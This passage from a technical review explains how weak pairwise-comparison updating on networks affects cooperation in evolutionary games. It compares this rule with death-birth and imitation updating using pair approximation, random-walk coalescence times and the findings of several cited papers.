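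The derivation has a more basic problem on an infinite square lattice, because neutral copying in one or two dimensions never settles into a lasting mixture. The copying histories of any two sites eventually meet and clusters keep growing, so the steady pair frequencies that the derivation assumes do not exist. Durrett's results require at least three dimensions for this reason. The equation is often compared with simulations on square lattices because they also have k = 4, but the derivation describes a random regular graph better.

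Most of these difficulties do not arise in games with equal gains from switching. In the donation game, for example, A's payoff lead is −c for any mixture of neighbours, so neither x′ nor the weight of the local term matters, and the network enters only through P. Coordination and snowdrift games depend on both P and x′.

Mathematicians have since proved part of the result without pair closure. Chen (2020), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, treats death-birth updating as a slightly perturbed voter model and proves that the shares of the strategies follow a replicator equation as the population grows. For typical populations, the proof requires a selection intensity w much larger than 1/N, so that selection outweighs chance, and much smaller than 1, so that local arrangements settle before selection changes the shares much.

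The theorem covers any number of strategies and needs neither a tree-like network nor a regular one. Its constants come from how random walks meet, as in Durrett's work. Chen does not recover the explicit 2006 formulas for general payoffs, even on large random regular graphs, although a non-rigorous version of the argument matches them for the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem therefore supports the form of the equation more firmly than it supports the number 1/(k − 2), and it does not cover the Fermi rule directly.

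### A finer approximation and its test

Pair closure implies that the number of B-players among an A-player's neighbours follows a binomial distribution, as if each neighbour's strategy were drawn independently. Takiguchi and Hasegawa drop this assumption by using the approximate master equation, which tracks the fraction of players with each combination of strategy and number of B-neighbours. With k = 4, there are ten such fractions to follow instead of x and one pair frequency. The method is more detailed than pair approximation but still not exact, because it treats all neighbours with the same strategy alike when it calculates how often they switch.

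They expand the Fermi rule to first order in β and let the ten fractions settle as they would in the voter model. The speed at which x changes then depends on only two averages. In the notation used here, their result is

dx/dt = (β/2) × k × P × [A's well-mixed payoff lead at x′],

where P and x′ now come from the master equation and not from pair closure. For the donation game, this gives −(β/2) × k × P × c, which is negative as long as any A–B links exist. The decline of cooperators under weak pairwise comparison therefore does not depend on the shape of the neighbour distribution.

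To get explicit numbers, Takiguchi and Hasegawa still have to cut off a chain of equations for the moments of the neighbour distribution (its mean, its mean square and so on). Cutting it off at the second moment gives exactly Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation. Cutting it off at a higher moment can improve on pair approximation, as it did for an infectious disease model in the same paper. For the voter model, cutting it off at the second moment already gave a number of A–B links nearly identical to that from a full numerical solution of the master equation.

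For the donation game, the equation can be solved for the share of cooperators at any time t:

x(t) = 1/[1 + (1/x₀ − 1) exp(βk(k − 2)ct/(2(k − 1)))],

where x₀ is the starting share. Takiguchi and Hasegawa compared this curve with simulations on a random regular graph of 100,000 players with k = 4, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 1/300, averaged over 1,000 runs. These values make the exponent t/225, so a population that starts with 50% cooperators has 27% after 225 units of time.

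The simulations agreed closely with both the curve and the numerical solution of the master equation. They clearly disagreed with a mean-field calculation, which assumes that strategies are distributed at random over the network. This assumption overstates the number of A–B links, so cooperators die out too fast in the calculation.

This test suits the approximation well because βΔ is always small and Nβ is about 333, large enough that chance has little effect on the average path. But the game has equal gains from switching, so every value of the local term's weight consistent with the same P would give the same curve. The test therefore confirms the number of A–B links and the separation of time scales, but not the weight of the local term.

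The snowdrift simulations by McAvoy and Hauert are more informative here because that game does not have equal gains from switching. McAvoy and Hauert attribute the small deviations from their predictions to the finite β and the population of only 500. Pair closure could also contribute slightly, and a test on a much larger random graph with a coordination or snowdrift game would separate these effects.

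### Games played in groups

In many social situations, the payoff depends on the whole group. If one member's contribution to a shared fund is enough to punish defectors, a second contributor adds nothing, and no set of two-player games reproduces that payoff. In their 2024 paper on multiplayer games, Wang and colleagues extended the pairwise-comparison equation to such cases, for any number of strategies.

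Each player again takes part in k + 1 games, its own and those of its neighbours. A payoff function gives what a player earns for each combination of its own strategy and the strategies of its k co-players. With four co-players and three strategies, there are 15 combinations of co-player strategies, so the game has 45 payoffs.

The derivation follows the same steps as for two-player games. The halves cancel, the linear terms remain, and pairs settle at the same frequencies as before, since these do not depend on the game. The result is

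dx_i/dt = (β/2) x_i (π_i⁽⁰⁾ − π_i⁽¹⁾),

where π_i⁽⁰⁾ is the expected total payoff of an i-player and π_i⁽¹⁾ is the expected total payoff of an i-player's neighbour. A strategy spreads if its players earn more than their own neighbours do.

This rewrites the earlier formula, P times the mean of Δ. Links between two i-players add the same amount to both averages and cancel, leaving only links to players with other strategies. For n strategies, the equations require at most n(2n − 1) expected payoffs, or 15 for three strategies, so they are easy to write down even when the payoff function is complicated.

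Wang and colleagues applied the equation to public goods games with punishment. Without punishment, the network does not affect the outcome under this rule. Cooperators spread if the multiplier of the common pool is larger than the group size k + 1, as in a well-mixed population. Any effect that appears after punishers join is therefore due to them.

In one version, punishers contribute to the pool and pay a cost for each defector in the group, and each defector loses a fixed fine for each punisher. In a well-mixed population, defectors take over from some starting points however large the fine is. On a regular graph with k = 4, a pool multiplier of 3, a contribution of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.7, defectors no longer take over from any starting point when the fine is above about 4.6, and the population ends up with only cooperators and punishers. When the fine is below 0.9, defectors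 take over from more starting points on the network than in a well-mixed population.

Wang and colleagues compared the predicted regions with earlier simulations at a selection intensity of 2, far outside the range of the derivation. The diagrams agreed in their main features, but the boundaries between regions were in different places, and some simulated outcomes have only rough counterparts in the weak-selection theory.

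The derivation assumes that the network has no triangles, because two co-players in a group who are also neighbours would meet in additional games. For two-strategy public goods games under pairwise comparison, the results nevertheless match those of a more exact method that allows triangles. Wang and colleagues still recommend applying the equation only to triangle-free networks. Longer loops can also change the constants, as they do on the cubic lattice, which has no triangles.

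### Players who differ from one another

McAvoy and Hauert let the payoff table depend on where the two players are, so that cooperating might cost more in a poor location than in a rich one. They prove, within pair approximation, that under weak selection this reduces to a game with a single payoff table, which is the average of the individual tables over all links in the network.

This follows from the first two steps of the derivation. Payoffs enter only through the mean of Δ, and the pair frequencies come from random copying, which payoffs do not affect. To first order in β, then, no strategy is more common in rich locations than in poor ones, and only the average payoff table matters. This no longer holds under stronger selection. In simulations of a snowdrift game under death-birth updating with β = 0.5, the population with mixed costs did not behave like the average of the populations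 with uniform costs.

The average may still depend on how the locations are connected, but not if each payoff is the sum of two parts, one depending on each player's location. The donation game is an example. A cooperator's cost depends on its own location, and the benefit it receives depends on the other player's location, so only the average cost and the average benefit matter.

In a snowdrift game where two cooperators divide the shovelling so that both bear the same cost, the payoff is not such a sum. McAvoy and Hauert simulated pairwise comparison on two random networks of 500 locations, with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 0.5 at half the locations and 5.5 at the other half. The average payoff for mutual cooperation was 3.07 on one network and 2.96 on the other, and the share of cooperators changed at different rates. The paper swaps the local-competition terms for death-birth and birth-death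 updating, but its term for pairwise comparison is correct.

Pairwise-comparison and birth-death updating are no longer equivalent when the players themselves differ, for example in strength or wealth. Under pairwise comparison, a player copies a neighbour's strategy but not the neighbour's traits, so traits stay where they are and the result for locations applies unchanged. Under birth-death updating, offspring can inherit their parents' traits along with the strategy, so each combination of trait and strategy behaves like a separate strategy. Cooperators with a low cost can then spread for a while by replacing cooperators with a higher cost, although defectors eventually replace them all.

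## Why does weak pairwise comparison fail to favour cooperation when other copying rules succeed?

In the donation game, both parts of the bracket in the network equation are multiples of the cost. In a well-mixed population, a cooperator earns c less per game than a defector. The local term is (b − c − c − b − 0)/(k − 2) = −2c/(k − 2). Together they come to −ck/(k − 2), so

dx/dt = −[βk(k − 2)c/(2(k − 1))] × x(1 − x).

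To first order in β, the speed at which cooperators decline does not depend on b, the benefit their help gives the recipient. The network only slows the decline. With payoffs averaged over four neighbours, cooperators disappear two-thirds as fast as in a well-mixed population, because clustering leaves fewer links between cooperators and defectors.

Under weak pairwise comparison, cooperators die out even though clustering gives them better neighbourhoods and a higher average payoff. With k = 4 and half the population cooperating, two-thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, but only one-third of a defector's do. If b = 5 and c = 1, the average cooperator earns 9.3 in total and the average defector 6.7.

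### The benefit cancels across a link

Strategies spread only across links between a cooperator and a defector, and the players on these links have atypical neighbourhoods. When k = 4 and x = 1/2, as before, a linked cooperator and defector each have three other neighbours. On average, two of the cooperator's other neighbours cooperate, but only one of the defector's does. This gap of exactly one holds for every k and x, because random copying settles at q(A|A) − q(A|B) = 1/(k − 1) and each player has k − 1 other neighbours.

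When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours. The defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, which makes up the difference. Both therefore have two cooperating neighbours on average and receive 2b. The cooperator also pays 4c, so on average it earns 4c less, however large b is.

In the lattice example, the cooperator M earned more than the defector F because M had three cooperating neighbours and F had one. But random copying also produces links where the defector has more cooperating neighbours, and on average the two kinds of link balance.

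Within pair approximation, the same reasoning covers every two-player prisoner's dilemma, not only the donation game. On average, a linked cooperator and defector have the same fraction x′ of cooperating neighbours. Defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating against either kind of neighbour, so it also gives a higher payoff against any mixture of them.

### Comparing two neighbours with each other

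Under death-birth updating, a randomly chosen player gives up its strategy, and its neighbours compete to fill the place in proportion to their fitness. A cooperator can then compete with a defector who is not its neighbour. Both are linked to the player in the middle, so whatever that player's strategy was, both received the same from it. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, and now nothing cancels this advantage. On average it receives b more than the defector and pays kc, so it does better if

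b/c > k.

Under death-birth updating with four neighbours, selection favours cooperation if the benefit is more than four times the cost, an instance of the rule Ohtsuki and colleagues published in 2006. In the running example, b = 3 and c = 1, so cooperation fails under death-birth updating as well as under pairwise comparison.

Imitation updating lies between the two rules. The focal player keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to the fitness of each of the k + 1 players. This adds a comparison between the focal player and its neighbours, in which cooperators lose, so the threshold rises to b/c > k + 2.

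The network equation gives the same thresholds. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, sets out the local terms for each rule, which take the place of (a_AA + a_AB − a_BA − a_BB)/(k − 2):

- for death-birth updating, [(k + 1)a_AA + a_AB − a_BA − (k + 1)a_BB]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)];
- for imitation updating, [(k + 3)a_AA + 3a_AB − 3a_BA − (k + 3)a_BB]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)].

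With the donation game's payoffs, the bracket becomes k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] under death-birth updating and k[b − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] under imitation updating. Both rules give more weight to the payoff a strategy earns against itself, and cooperators do well against each other. Pairwise comparison gives equal weight to a_AA − a_BB = b − c and a_AB − a_BA = −(b + c), so the b terms cancel.

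Simulations show that death-birth updating can favour cooperation under weak selection. In *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2009) placed one cooperator at random among 99 defectors on random regular graphs with k = 4 and ran death-birth updating ten million times for each setting. Under weak selection, the cooperator took over more often than the 1% expected under neutral drift when b/c was 10, and less often when it was 2. They left out pairwise comparison because its weak-selection equivalent, birth-death updating, never favours cooperation in this game.

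### Why the order of birth and death does not matter

The names of the rules suggest that the order of birth and death makes the difference. But there are two versions of each order, depending on whether fitness affects who reproduces or who dies. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares all four under weak selection. On isothermal graphs, which include all regular graphs, the results for the donation game are:

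| Rule | Who competes | Can cooperation succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth, fitness affects births | neighbours of the player who dies | yes |
| Birth-death, fitness affects deaths | neighbours of the player who reproduces | yes |
| Birth-death, fitness affects births | in effect, linked players | no |
| Death-birth, fitness affects deaths | in effect, linked players | no |

In the two versions that fail, each player on a mixed link replaces the other at a rate that depends on the fitness of only one of them. The strategy whose player earns more on that link therefore gains, just as under pairwise comparison. In the two versions that succeed, the competitors share a neighbour and need not be linked to each other.

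*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) gives the same explanation for death-birth updating, that players who compete for a vacant site tend not to be neighbours. This is a good intuition but incomplete. On a square lattice where each player also interacts with its diagonal neighbours, many competitors play against each other. Yet the critical ratio for the donation game on a regular graph depends only on the number of players and the number of neighbours, so links between competitors don't change it.

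### A family of rules

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, joined these copying rules into one family with two parameters. The focal player looks at s of its k neighbours, chosen at random, and gives its own payoff a weight θ between 0 and 1. With fitness F = exp(βπ), it copies neighbour j with probability

(1 − θ)F_j / [(1 − θ) × (total fitness of the s neighbours) + θsF_focal],

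and otherwise keeps its strategy. The familiar rules are special cases:

- Pairwise comparison has s = 1 and θ = 1/2, which turns the formula into the Fermi rule.
- Death-birth updating has s = k and θ = 0.
- Imitation updating has s = k and θ = 1/(k + 1), so that the focal player's fitness counts as much as each neighbour's.

If s = 1 and θ = 0, the focal player always copies the one neighbour it looks at, so evolution is neutral drift at any β.

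For the donation game on a regular graph of N players, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio under weak selection is

(b/c)* = [2θ(N − 1) + (1 − θ)R(N − 2)k] / [−2θ + (1 − θ)R(N − 2k)], where R = (s − 1)/[s(k − 1)].

If this ratio is positive, selection favours cooperators when b/c exceeds it. When s = 1, as in pairwise comparison, R is zero and θ cancels, leaving (b/c)* = 1 − N. This is negative, so no positive benefit is large enough. The result is the same for any positive θ, so the failure does not depend on setting θ = 1/2.

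In a large population, the formula for s of at least 2 simplifies to

(b/c)* = k + 2(k − 1) × [s/(s − 1)] × [θ/(1 − θ)].

The table gives the results for four neighbours.

| Neighbours consulted, s | Own payoff ignored (θ = 0) | Own payoff counts as much as each neighbour's (θ = 1/(s + 1)) | Own payoff counts as much as all of theirs together (θ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neutral drift | never | never |
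| 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

If players ignore their own payoffs, comparing two neighbours is as good for cooperation as comparing all four. If they consider their own payoffs, cooperation becomes easier as they consult more neighbours. The step from one neighbour to two matters most because it makes cooperation possible.

Wang and colleagues also let players differ in how many neighbours they consult. In a population of 100 with five neighbours each, they compared the case where every player consults three neighbours with mixtures where players consult three on average. The mixtures generally made cooperation harder when players took their own payoffs into account. Each extra neighbour consulted lowers the threshold for cooperation by less than the one before, so players who consult few neighbours raise it more than those who consult many reduce it.

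### Competition one step and two steps away

To explain the formula, Wang and colleagues use random walks, in which each step goes to a random neighbour. Let u₀ be the expected payoff of a cooperator, u₁ that of a random neighbour of a cooperator, and u₂ that of a random neighbour of that neighbour. Weak selection favours cooperators if

2θ(s/k)(u₀ − u₁) + (1 − θ)[(s − 1)/(k − 1)](u₀ − u₂) > 0.

The term with u₁ describes competition between linked players. The focal player consults s of its k neighbours, so it consults a particular neighbour with probability s/k. The factor of 2 arises because a cooperator competes with its neighbour both when the cooperator is focal and when the neighbour is.

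The term with u₂ describes competition between two neighbours of the same focal player. If the focal player consults one of them, it also consults the other with probability (s − 1)/(k − 1). Under pairwise comparison the focal player consults only one neighbour (s = 1), so this probability is zero and only competition between linked players remains.

Here are the three payoffs, averaged per game, on a large random regular graph with k = 4, c = 1 and half the population cooperating:

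| | b = 3 | b = 5 | b = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, u₀ | 1.00 | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| Neighbour of a cooperator, u₁ | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Neighbour of that neighbour, u₂ | 1.08 | 2.25 | 3.42 |

A cooperator earns 0.33 less than its average neighbour at every b, so pairwise comparison never favours it. It earns less than players two steps away at b = 3 but more at b = 5, and death-birth updating favours it only when it earns more than they do. Imitation updating gives a weight of 0.4 to the payoff difference with neighbours and 0.8 to the difference with players two steps away. The weighted sum is negative at b = 5 and positive at b = 7.

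The random walks also show why b cannot help under pairwise comparison. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the chance that a player reached after 0, 1, 2 or more random steps from a cooperator also cooperates. A player n steps away pays c with probability s_n and receives b from a random neighbour with probability s_(n+1), so u_n = −c·s_n + b·s_(n+1) and

u₀ − u₁ = −c(s₀ − s₁) + b(s₁ − s₂).

The benefit favours cooperation only if a cooperator's neighbours cooperate more often than the neighbours of those neighbours. Under random copying in a very large population, the two groups cooperate equally often (s₁ = s₂). The cooperator's neighbour copied its strategy from a random neighbour of its own, which is a player two steps from the cooperator or sometimes the cooperator itself. The neighbour is therefore as likely to cooperate as a player reached by taking two random steps from the cooperator.

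In a finite population, there is a small correction because the population is slowly drifting towards a single strategy. On a regular graph, s_n − s_(n+1) is proportional to Np_n − 1, where p_n is the chance that a random walk is back at its starting point after n steps. Since p₀ = 1 and p₁ = 0, the condition u₀ > u₁ becomes

−c(N − 1) − b > 0.

Under weak pairwise comparison on a regular network, the benefit b counts slightly against cooperators. The condition for selection to favour cooperation is the same as in a well-mixed population of N players, where a cooperator always earns (N − 1)c + b less than a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma with 20 players, b = 2 and c = 1, this difference is 19 + 2 = 21. A strategy with a negative b can satisfy the condition. In a population of 20, weak selection favours a strategy that loses 1 to harm a partner by more than 19, because the partner is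 also a competitor.

For death-birth updating, the condition is u₀ > u₂. Since p₂ = 1/k, the same steps give

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k),

which requires N to be larger than 2k and approaches k as the population grows. With k = 4 and N = 100, the threshold is 4.26.

Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, proved that birth-death updating under weak selection never favours cooperation, however many cooperators there are and wherever they start. On a regular graph, pairwise comparison changes fixation probabilities by the same amount as birth-death updating does, to first order, so the result also holds for pairwise comparison.

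### Games played in groups

In public goods games where each player joins its own group and those of its neighbours, weak pairwise comparison on an infinitely large network favours contributors if the pool multiplier r exceeds the group size k + 1. With a finite number of players N, on networks that look the same from every player's position, r must exceed

r* = (k + 1)(N − 1)/(N − k − 1).

This result follows from the model of Wang and colleagues. Wang and Szolnoki derive it directly from u₀ > u₁ in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (2023). On a square lattice with k = 4, the threshold for favouring cooperation is 6 for 25 players, 5.05 for 400 and 5 for a very large population.

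When r is larger than k + 1, a contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in, whatever the others do, so pairwise comparison favours contributors only when there is no longer a dilemma. The threshold for r is again the same as in a well-mixed population, where groups of k + 1 are drawn at random from N players. If the group is the whole population, as in the game that Foster and colleagues studied, the threshold is infinite.

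Other rules favour contributions while the dilemma still exists. For very large square lattices, Wang and Szolnoki give these thresholds for r:

| Neighbours per player | Group size | Pairwise comparison | Imitation updating | Death-birth updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.95 | 3.57 |
| 8, including diagonals | 9 | 9 | 6.23 | 5.79 |

The paper also adds inertia to imitation updating by multiplying the focal player's fitness by exp(τ). As τ increases, the threshold on the lattice with four neighbours rises from the death-birth value of 3.57, through 3.95 at τ = 0, towards the pairwise-comparison value of 5.

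Wang and Szolnoki attribute the harm from inertia to slower clustering. In their simulations on a lattice of 10,000 players, cooperators had formed much smaller clusters after 100 rounds when inertia was high. But inertia also slows copying under pairwise comparison, where they found no effect on the threshold in either the mathematics or simulations. A better explanation is that a larger weight on the focal player's own fitness shifts competition from players two steps apart to linked players. Under pairwise comparison, all competition is already between linked players, so inertia does not change who competes.

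Wang and colleagues report one exception to the pattern that consulting more neighbours helps cooperation. In group games on networks with few triangles, the threshold can be lower when players rely more on their own payoff and consult fewer neighbours. According to their formula, on a network with no triangles this happens only if N is smaller than (k² + k + 2)/2, which is 11 players when k = 4. With 30 players, ten neighbours each and no triangles, the threshold is r = 16.8 under pairwise comparison and 22.9 under death-birth updating. Both values exceed the group size of 11, so players already get back more from their own contribution than they put in. The exception does not help with social dilemmas, because wherever the pattern reverses, the pairwise-comparison threshold is above the group size and the other thresholds are at least as high.

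### The snowdrift game

Under pairwise comparison, the network does not change the condition for cooperation in the donation game or the linear public goods game, but it can change the outcome in other games.

In the snowdrift game, shovelling costs c in total and gives both drivers a benefit b. If both shovel, they split the cost, so a_AA = b − c/2, a_AB = b − c, a_BA = b and a_BB = 0. A well-mixed population settles at a mixture in which the share of cooperators is 1 − c/(2b − c). Pairwise comparison on a network moves any such mixture further from one half, so it helps cooperators if they would be the majority in a well-mixed population and harms them if they would be the minority. It therefore helps them when b/c > 3/2, whatever the number of neighbours k. Ohtsuki and Nowak derived the same condition for birth-death updating.

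For k = 4, the network equations give the following shares of cooperators:

| b/c | Well-mixed | Pairwise comparison | Imitation updating | Death-birth updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 33% | 17% | 55% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 79% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

Under pairwise comparison, defectors die out when b/c is high enough, and cooperators die out when it is low enough. With k = 4, these thresholds are 2.5 and 7/6. In a well-mixed population, the two strategies coexist whenever b is larger than c. Death-birth and imitation updating always raise the share of cooperators above the well-mixed level.

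Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that the harmful effect at low b/c agrees qualitatively with Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli's 2004 simulations, in which spatial structure often inhibited cooperation in the snowdrift game. Those simulations did not use weak selection, so the numbers are not comparable.

### A coordination game

Ohtsuki and Nowak also study a game in which each strategy is the best reply to itself, with payoffs a_AA = a, a_AB = 0, a_BA = 1 and a_BB = 2, where a is between 1 and 3. If a is larger than 2, everyone earns more when all play A than when all play B. But B is safer for a player who does not know what its partner will do. Against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy, B earns 1.5 on average and A earns a/2, which is less than 1.5 because a is below 3. This makes B the risk-dominant strategy.

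In a well-mixed population, A takes over if its starting share is above the tipping point 2/(1 + a), which is 57.1% for a = 2.5. On a regular graph with k = 3 under pairwise comparison, the tipping point rises to 3 × 0.571 − 1 = 71.4%. This enlarges B's basin of attraction, the range of starting points from which the population ends up with B.

Suppose 60% of the population plays A. In a well-mixed population, 60% of every player's opponents play A, which is enough for A to spread. On the network, strategies spread only across mixed links, and the players on those links have on average (0.6 + 1)/3 = 53% A-neighbours. This is below the 57.1% at which A starts to earn more than B, so the B-players on these links earn more and A declines. The highest-earning A-players are deep inside clusters of A, where they have no B-neighbours to convert.

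With the same payoffs and k = 3, the tipping point is 50% under death-birth updating and 57.1% under imitation updating, which happens to equal the well-mixed value. A has the larger basin of attraction under death-birth updating if a is larger than 2.5, and under imitation updating if a is larger than 2.67. Pairwise comparison cannot change which strategy has the larger basin because it always moves the tipping point away from one half.

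These percentages come from pair approximation. On lattices with many short loops, the local term has more weight, which would push the tipping point under pairwise comparison even further from one half.

### When cooperation changes the game

Pairwise comparison can favour cooperation if today's behaviour changes tomorrow's payoffs. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) studies pairs who play a donation game with a large benefit b₁ after both have cooperated and a smaller benefit b₂ otherwise. A lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if

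(b₁ − b₂)/c > 2.

This condition applies when every pair's game can change at each step. If only the games near the updating player can change, the required ratio is slightly higher, about 2.3 with four neighbours. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) restates the condition for regular graphs with many more players than neighbours per player, and notes that only the difference between the two benefits matters.

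The advantage comes from a change in the payoff table. A cooperator still receives b₁ from another cooperator, but a defector receives only b₂ from a cooperator, because their pair has dropped to the less valuable game. Cooperating therefore becomes the best reply when more than a fraction c/(b₁ − b₂) of a player's partners cooperate. The condition above puts this threshold below one half, which makes cooperation risk-dominant. The same payoff table would favour cooperation by this measure in a large well-mixed population, so the advantage does not come from the network.

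### Games in which only the speed changes

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a_ij = −a_ji and two players with the same strategy earn nothing. The local term for strategy i against strategy j is then 2a_ij/(k − 2). Adding it to the original payoffs multiplies them all by k/(k − 2), which affects how fast the shares change but not the path they follow. With averaged payoffs, the dynamics run at (k − 2)/(k − 1) times their well-mixed speed, the same factor as in the donation game. For k = 4, this factor is two-thirds.

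Standard rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, so under pairwise comparison its cycles are the same on a regular network as in a well-mixed population, only slower. Ohtsuki and Nowak also examine a non-zero-sum version whose cycles grow in a well-mixed population until two of the three strategies die out. With three neighbours per player, the cycles still grow under pairwise comparison and birth-death updating, which share an equation, but they shrink under death-birth and imitation updating, and the population settles at a stable mixture of all three strategies.

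## Does the result hold on small or irregular networks?

Pair approximation describes an infinite network without short loops, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. An office or a school class has a few dozen members, many triangles and some people with far more contacts than others. For such networks, an exact calculation can replace pair approximation as long as selection is weak. It treats payoffs as a slight disturbance of random copying, works out how random copying arranges strategies on the network, and adds up the effect of the linear term over the course of that copying.

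### Tracing copies back until they meet

Under random copying, each strategy's history is a random walk over the network. On a finite connected network, the histories of any two players eventually meet at a common source. The meeting time τ_ij, or coalescence time, is the average time back to that source for players i and j. One unit of time is again N steps, so each player is focal once per unit on average.

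A focal player copies half the time under neutral drift, so one of the two histories moves about once per unit. Each is equally likely to be the one that moves. The meeting times therefore satisfy

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_m p_im τ_mj + ½ Σ_m p_jm τ_im, with τ_ii = 0,

where p_im is 1/k_i if m is one of i's k_i neighbours and zero otherwise. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, derive these equations for pairwise comparison. There is one equation for each pair of players, so a network of 100 players gives 4,950 linear equations, which a computer solves easily.

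In a ring of four players, any two players are either neighbours, with meeting time s, or opposite each other, with meeting time t. If two histories are at neighbours, the next move is equally likely to bring them together or put them opposite each other, so s = 1 + t/2. If they are opposite, any move makes them neighbours, so t = 1 + s. These equations give s = 3 and t = 4.

In a row of three players, which is also the smallest star, let s be the meeting time of the middle player and an end player, and let t be the meeting time of the two end players. If the end player's history moves, it meets the middle player's. If the middle player's history moves, it either meets the end player's or lands on the other end. So s = 1 + t/4 and t = 1 + s, which gives s = 5/3 and t = 8/3.

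Suppose one A-player starts at a random position among B-players and strategies then spread by chance. The expected number of steps in which player i uses A while player j uses B equals their meeting time τ_ij. The two can differ at a given step only if their histories have not met since the start. In that case, i's history leads back to the original A-player with probability 1/N. The histories take Nτ_ij steps on average to meet, so adding up this probability over those steps gives τ_ij.

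### Why players count in proportion to their neighbours

Random copying favours well-connected players, and weighting each player in proportion to its number of neighbours corrects for this. If players i and j are linked and have k_i and k_j neighbours, i looks at j with probability 1/k_i when i is focal, and j looks at i with probability 1/k_j when j is focal. A switch by i is therefore k_j/k_i times as frequent as a switch by j, but it counts k_i/k_j times as much, so the two factors cancel.

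With L links in the network, the weight of player i is k_i/(2L). Under neutral drift, the expected total weight of the A-players stays constant, and the actual total ends at 1 or 0. A strategy that starts with player i alone therefore takes over with probability k_i/(2L). For the row of three, this gives the probabilities stated in the first section, 1/2 for the middle player and 1/4 for each end player. In *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, McAvoy and Allen (2019) call this weight a player's reproductive value and define it for a broad class of copying rules. Under imitation updating, the weight is proportional to k_i + 1, because the focal player also considers its own strategy.

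### From meeting times to the chance of taking over

With selection, the chance of taking over is the starting weight plus everything that payoffs add to A's expected weight along the way. Take a link whose A-player earns Δ more than its B-player. In one step, the B-player switches with probability (1/N)(1/k_B)(1/2 + βΔ/4), and the A-player switches with probability (1/N)(1/k_A)(1/2 − βΔ/4). Multiplying each by the weight of the player who switches removes k_A and k_B, and the expected change in A's weight is

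(1/(2NL)) × [(1/2 + βΔ/4) − (1/2 − βΔ/4)] = (1/(2NL)) × βΔ/2.

The halves cancel as they do on a regular graph, and the factor 1/4 from the Fermi rule becomes 1/2 because either player on a link can copy the other. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* keeps the 1/4 explicit throughout this calculation for any two-player game with averaged payoffs.

Each change is already proportional to β, so we can add the changes up over the neutral history, where the meeting times give the number of steps that each pair spends in disagreement. For the donation game with averaged payoffs, the total depends on only two numbers. The first, τ₁, is the meeting time of two linked players, averaged over all links. The second, τ₂, is the same average for a player and someone two random steps away, who may be the player itself.

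The cost counts against cooperators for as long as linked players disagree, which contributes −cτ₁. The benefit depends on whether a cooperator has more cooperating neighbours than its own neighbours have, which contributes b(τ₂ − τ₁). If one of two linked histories moves, the histories are then two random steps apart, so averaging the meeting equation over all links gives τ₁ = 1 + τ₂. The benefit therefore always contributes exactly −b, and for a single cooperator placed at random

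ρ_C ≈ 1/N − (β/(2N)) × (cτ₁ + b).

So with averaged payoffs, pairwise comparison under weak selection does not favour cooperation in the donation game on any network, however small, clustered or irregular. On a regular graph, τ₁ = N − 1, which gives the critical ratio 1 − N from the previous section.

On the ring of four with b = 3 and c = 1, the formula gives 25% − 75% × β. At β = 0.01, this is 24.25%, and the exact probability is 24.26%. At β = 0.1, the formula gives 17.5%, and the exact probability is 18.1%.

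Unequal networks change the size of the effect. On a star, where all the other players are linked only to a central hub, τ₁ = 3 − 4/N. Histories meet quickly there because every second move leads to the hub. Selection against cooperation is much weaker than on a regular graph, and spite is favoured more easily. Among 100 players on a star, weak selection favours giving up 1 unit of payoff to reduce a partner's by 3. On a regular graph of the same size, the reduction would have to exceed 99.

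These methods first produced results for death-birth updating. Yu-Ting Chen proved the threshold for regular graphs in 2013, and Benjamin Allen and colleagues extended it to any network in 2017. Their critical ratio, which can be positive, is τ₂/(τ₃ − τ₁), where τ₃ is for players three steps apart. *Effects of Stochastic Games* cites work in which around 70% of networks can favour cooperation under death-birth updating, compared with none under pairwise comparison when payoffs are averaged.

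McAvoy and Allen prove a general first-order expansion for any starting arrangement, any fixed network and many copying rules. Without it, exact fixation probabilities would require an equation for each arrangement of strategies, of which 100 players have about 10³⁰. For games without equal gains from switching, a player's payoff depends on combinations of its own and its neighbour's strategy, so the calculation also needs the time until three histories merge. For 100 players, this adds 161,700 equations. Let T be this time for a player, a random neighbour and a random neighbour of that neighbour. Under pairwise comparison with averaged payoffs,

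ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (β/(2N)) × [(a_AB − a_BB)τ₁ − (a_BA − a_BB) + u(T − τ₁)],

where u = a_AA − a_AB − a_BA + a_BB as before. In a large well-mixed population, T is 4/3 of τ₁, and the formula reduces to the one-third rule.

### Adding payoffs instead of averaging them

If players add up their payoffs, well-connected players can earn far more than others, and cooperation can succeed. McAvoy and colleagues also found that the result depends on how the cost and the benefit grow with the number of neighbours, a question that makes no real difference on a regular graph. They compare three main kinds of help, each of which they call a social good:

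- The cooperator pays c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. This is the donation game.
- The cooperator pays c once and divides a benefit b among its neighbours, as when someone gives away a fixed amount of money.
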